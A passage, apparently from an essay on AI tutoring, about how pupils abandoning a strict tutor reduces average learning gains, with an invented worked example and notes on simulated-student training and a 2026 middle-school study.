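A difficulty can help only the pupils who keep working at it, and a pupil at home can close the tutor, paste the question into another chatbot or skip the homework. Participants in the memory experiments had little reason to avoid the difficult task, and Macina and colleagues' simulated student could not leave the conversation.

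Suppose a share s of pupils stay with a tutor and gain G, while the rest leave and gain L, which is negative if they do worse than they would have with no tutor. Then

average gain = s × G + (1 − s) × L

In an invented example, a strict tutor asks five questions before it explains anything, and a lenient tutor asks only one. Pupils who stay gain 0.30 standard deviations with the strict tutor and 0.20 with the lenient one. Pupils who leave copy their answers from another chatbot and lose 0.10. If 40% stay with the strict tutor, the average gain is 0.12 − 0.06, or 0.06. If 80% stay with the lenient tutor, it is 0.16 − 0.02, or 0.14. The strict tutor would have to keep more than 60% of its pupils to exceed that 0.14.

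The usual training setup scores complete conversations with students who always reply, so it takes no account of pupils who leave. A developer could let simulated students quit, much as Zhai and colleagues do with vocabulary learners, but would need to know when real pupils give up. The edits by Eedi's tutors are one possible source, since many were made where an experienced tutor thought another question would do more harm than good. Rewarding the AI tutor simply for keeping pupils in the conversation would be risky, because pupils also stay with a chatbot that does their homework.

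Requiring pupils to use an AI tutor may not achieve much by itself. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County, some of whom had to use an AI tutor after making a mistake. According to Oreopoulos and Low, AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.
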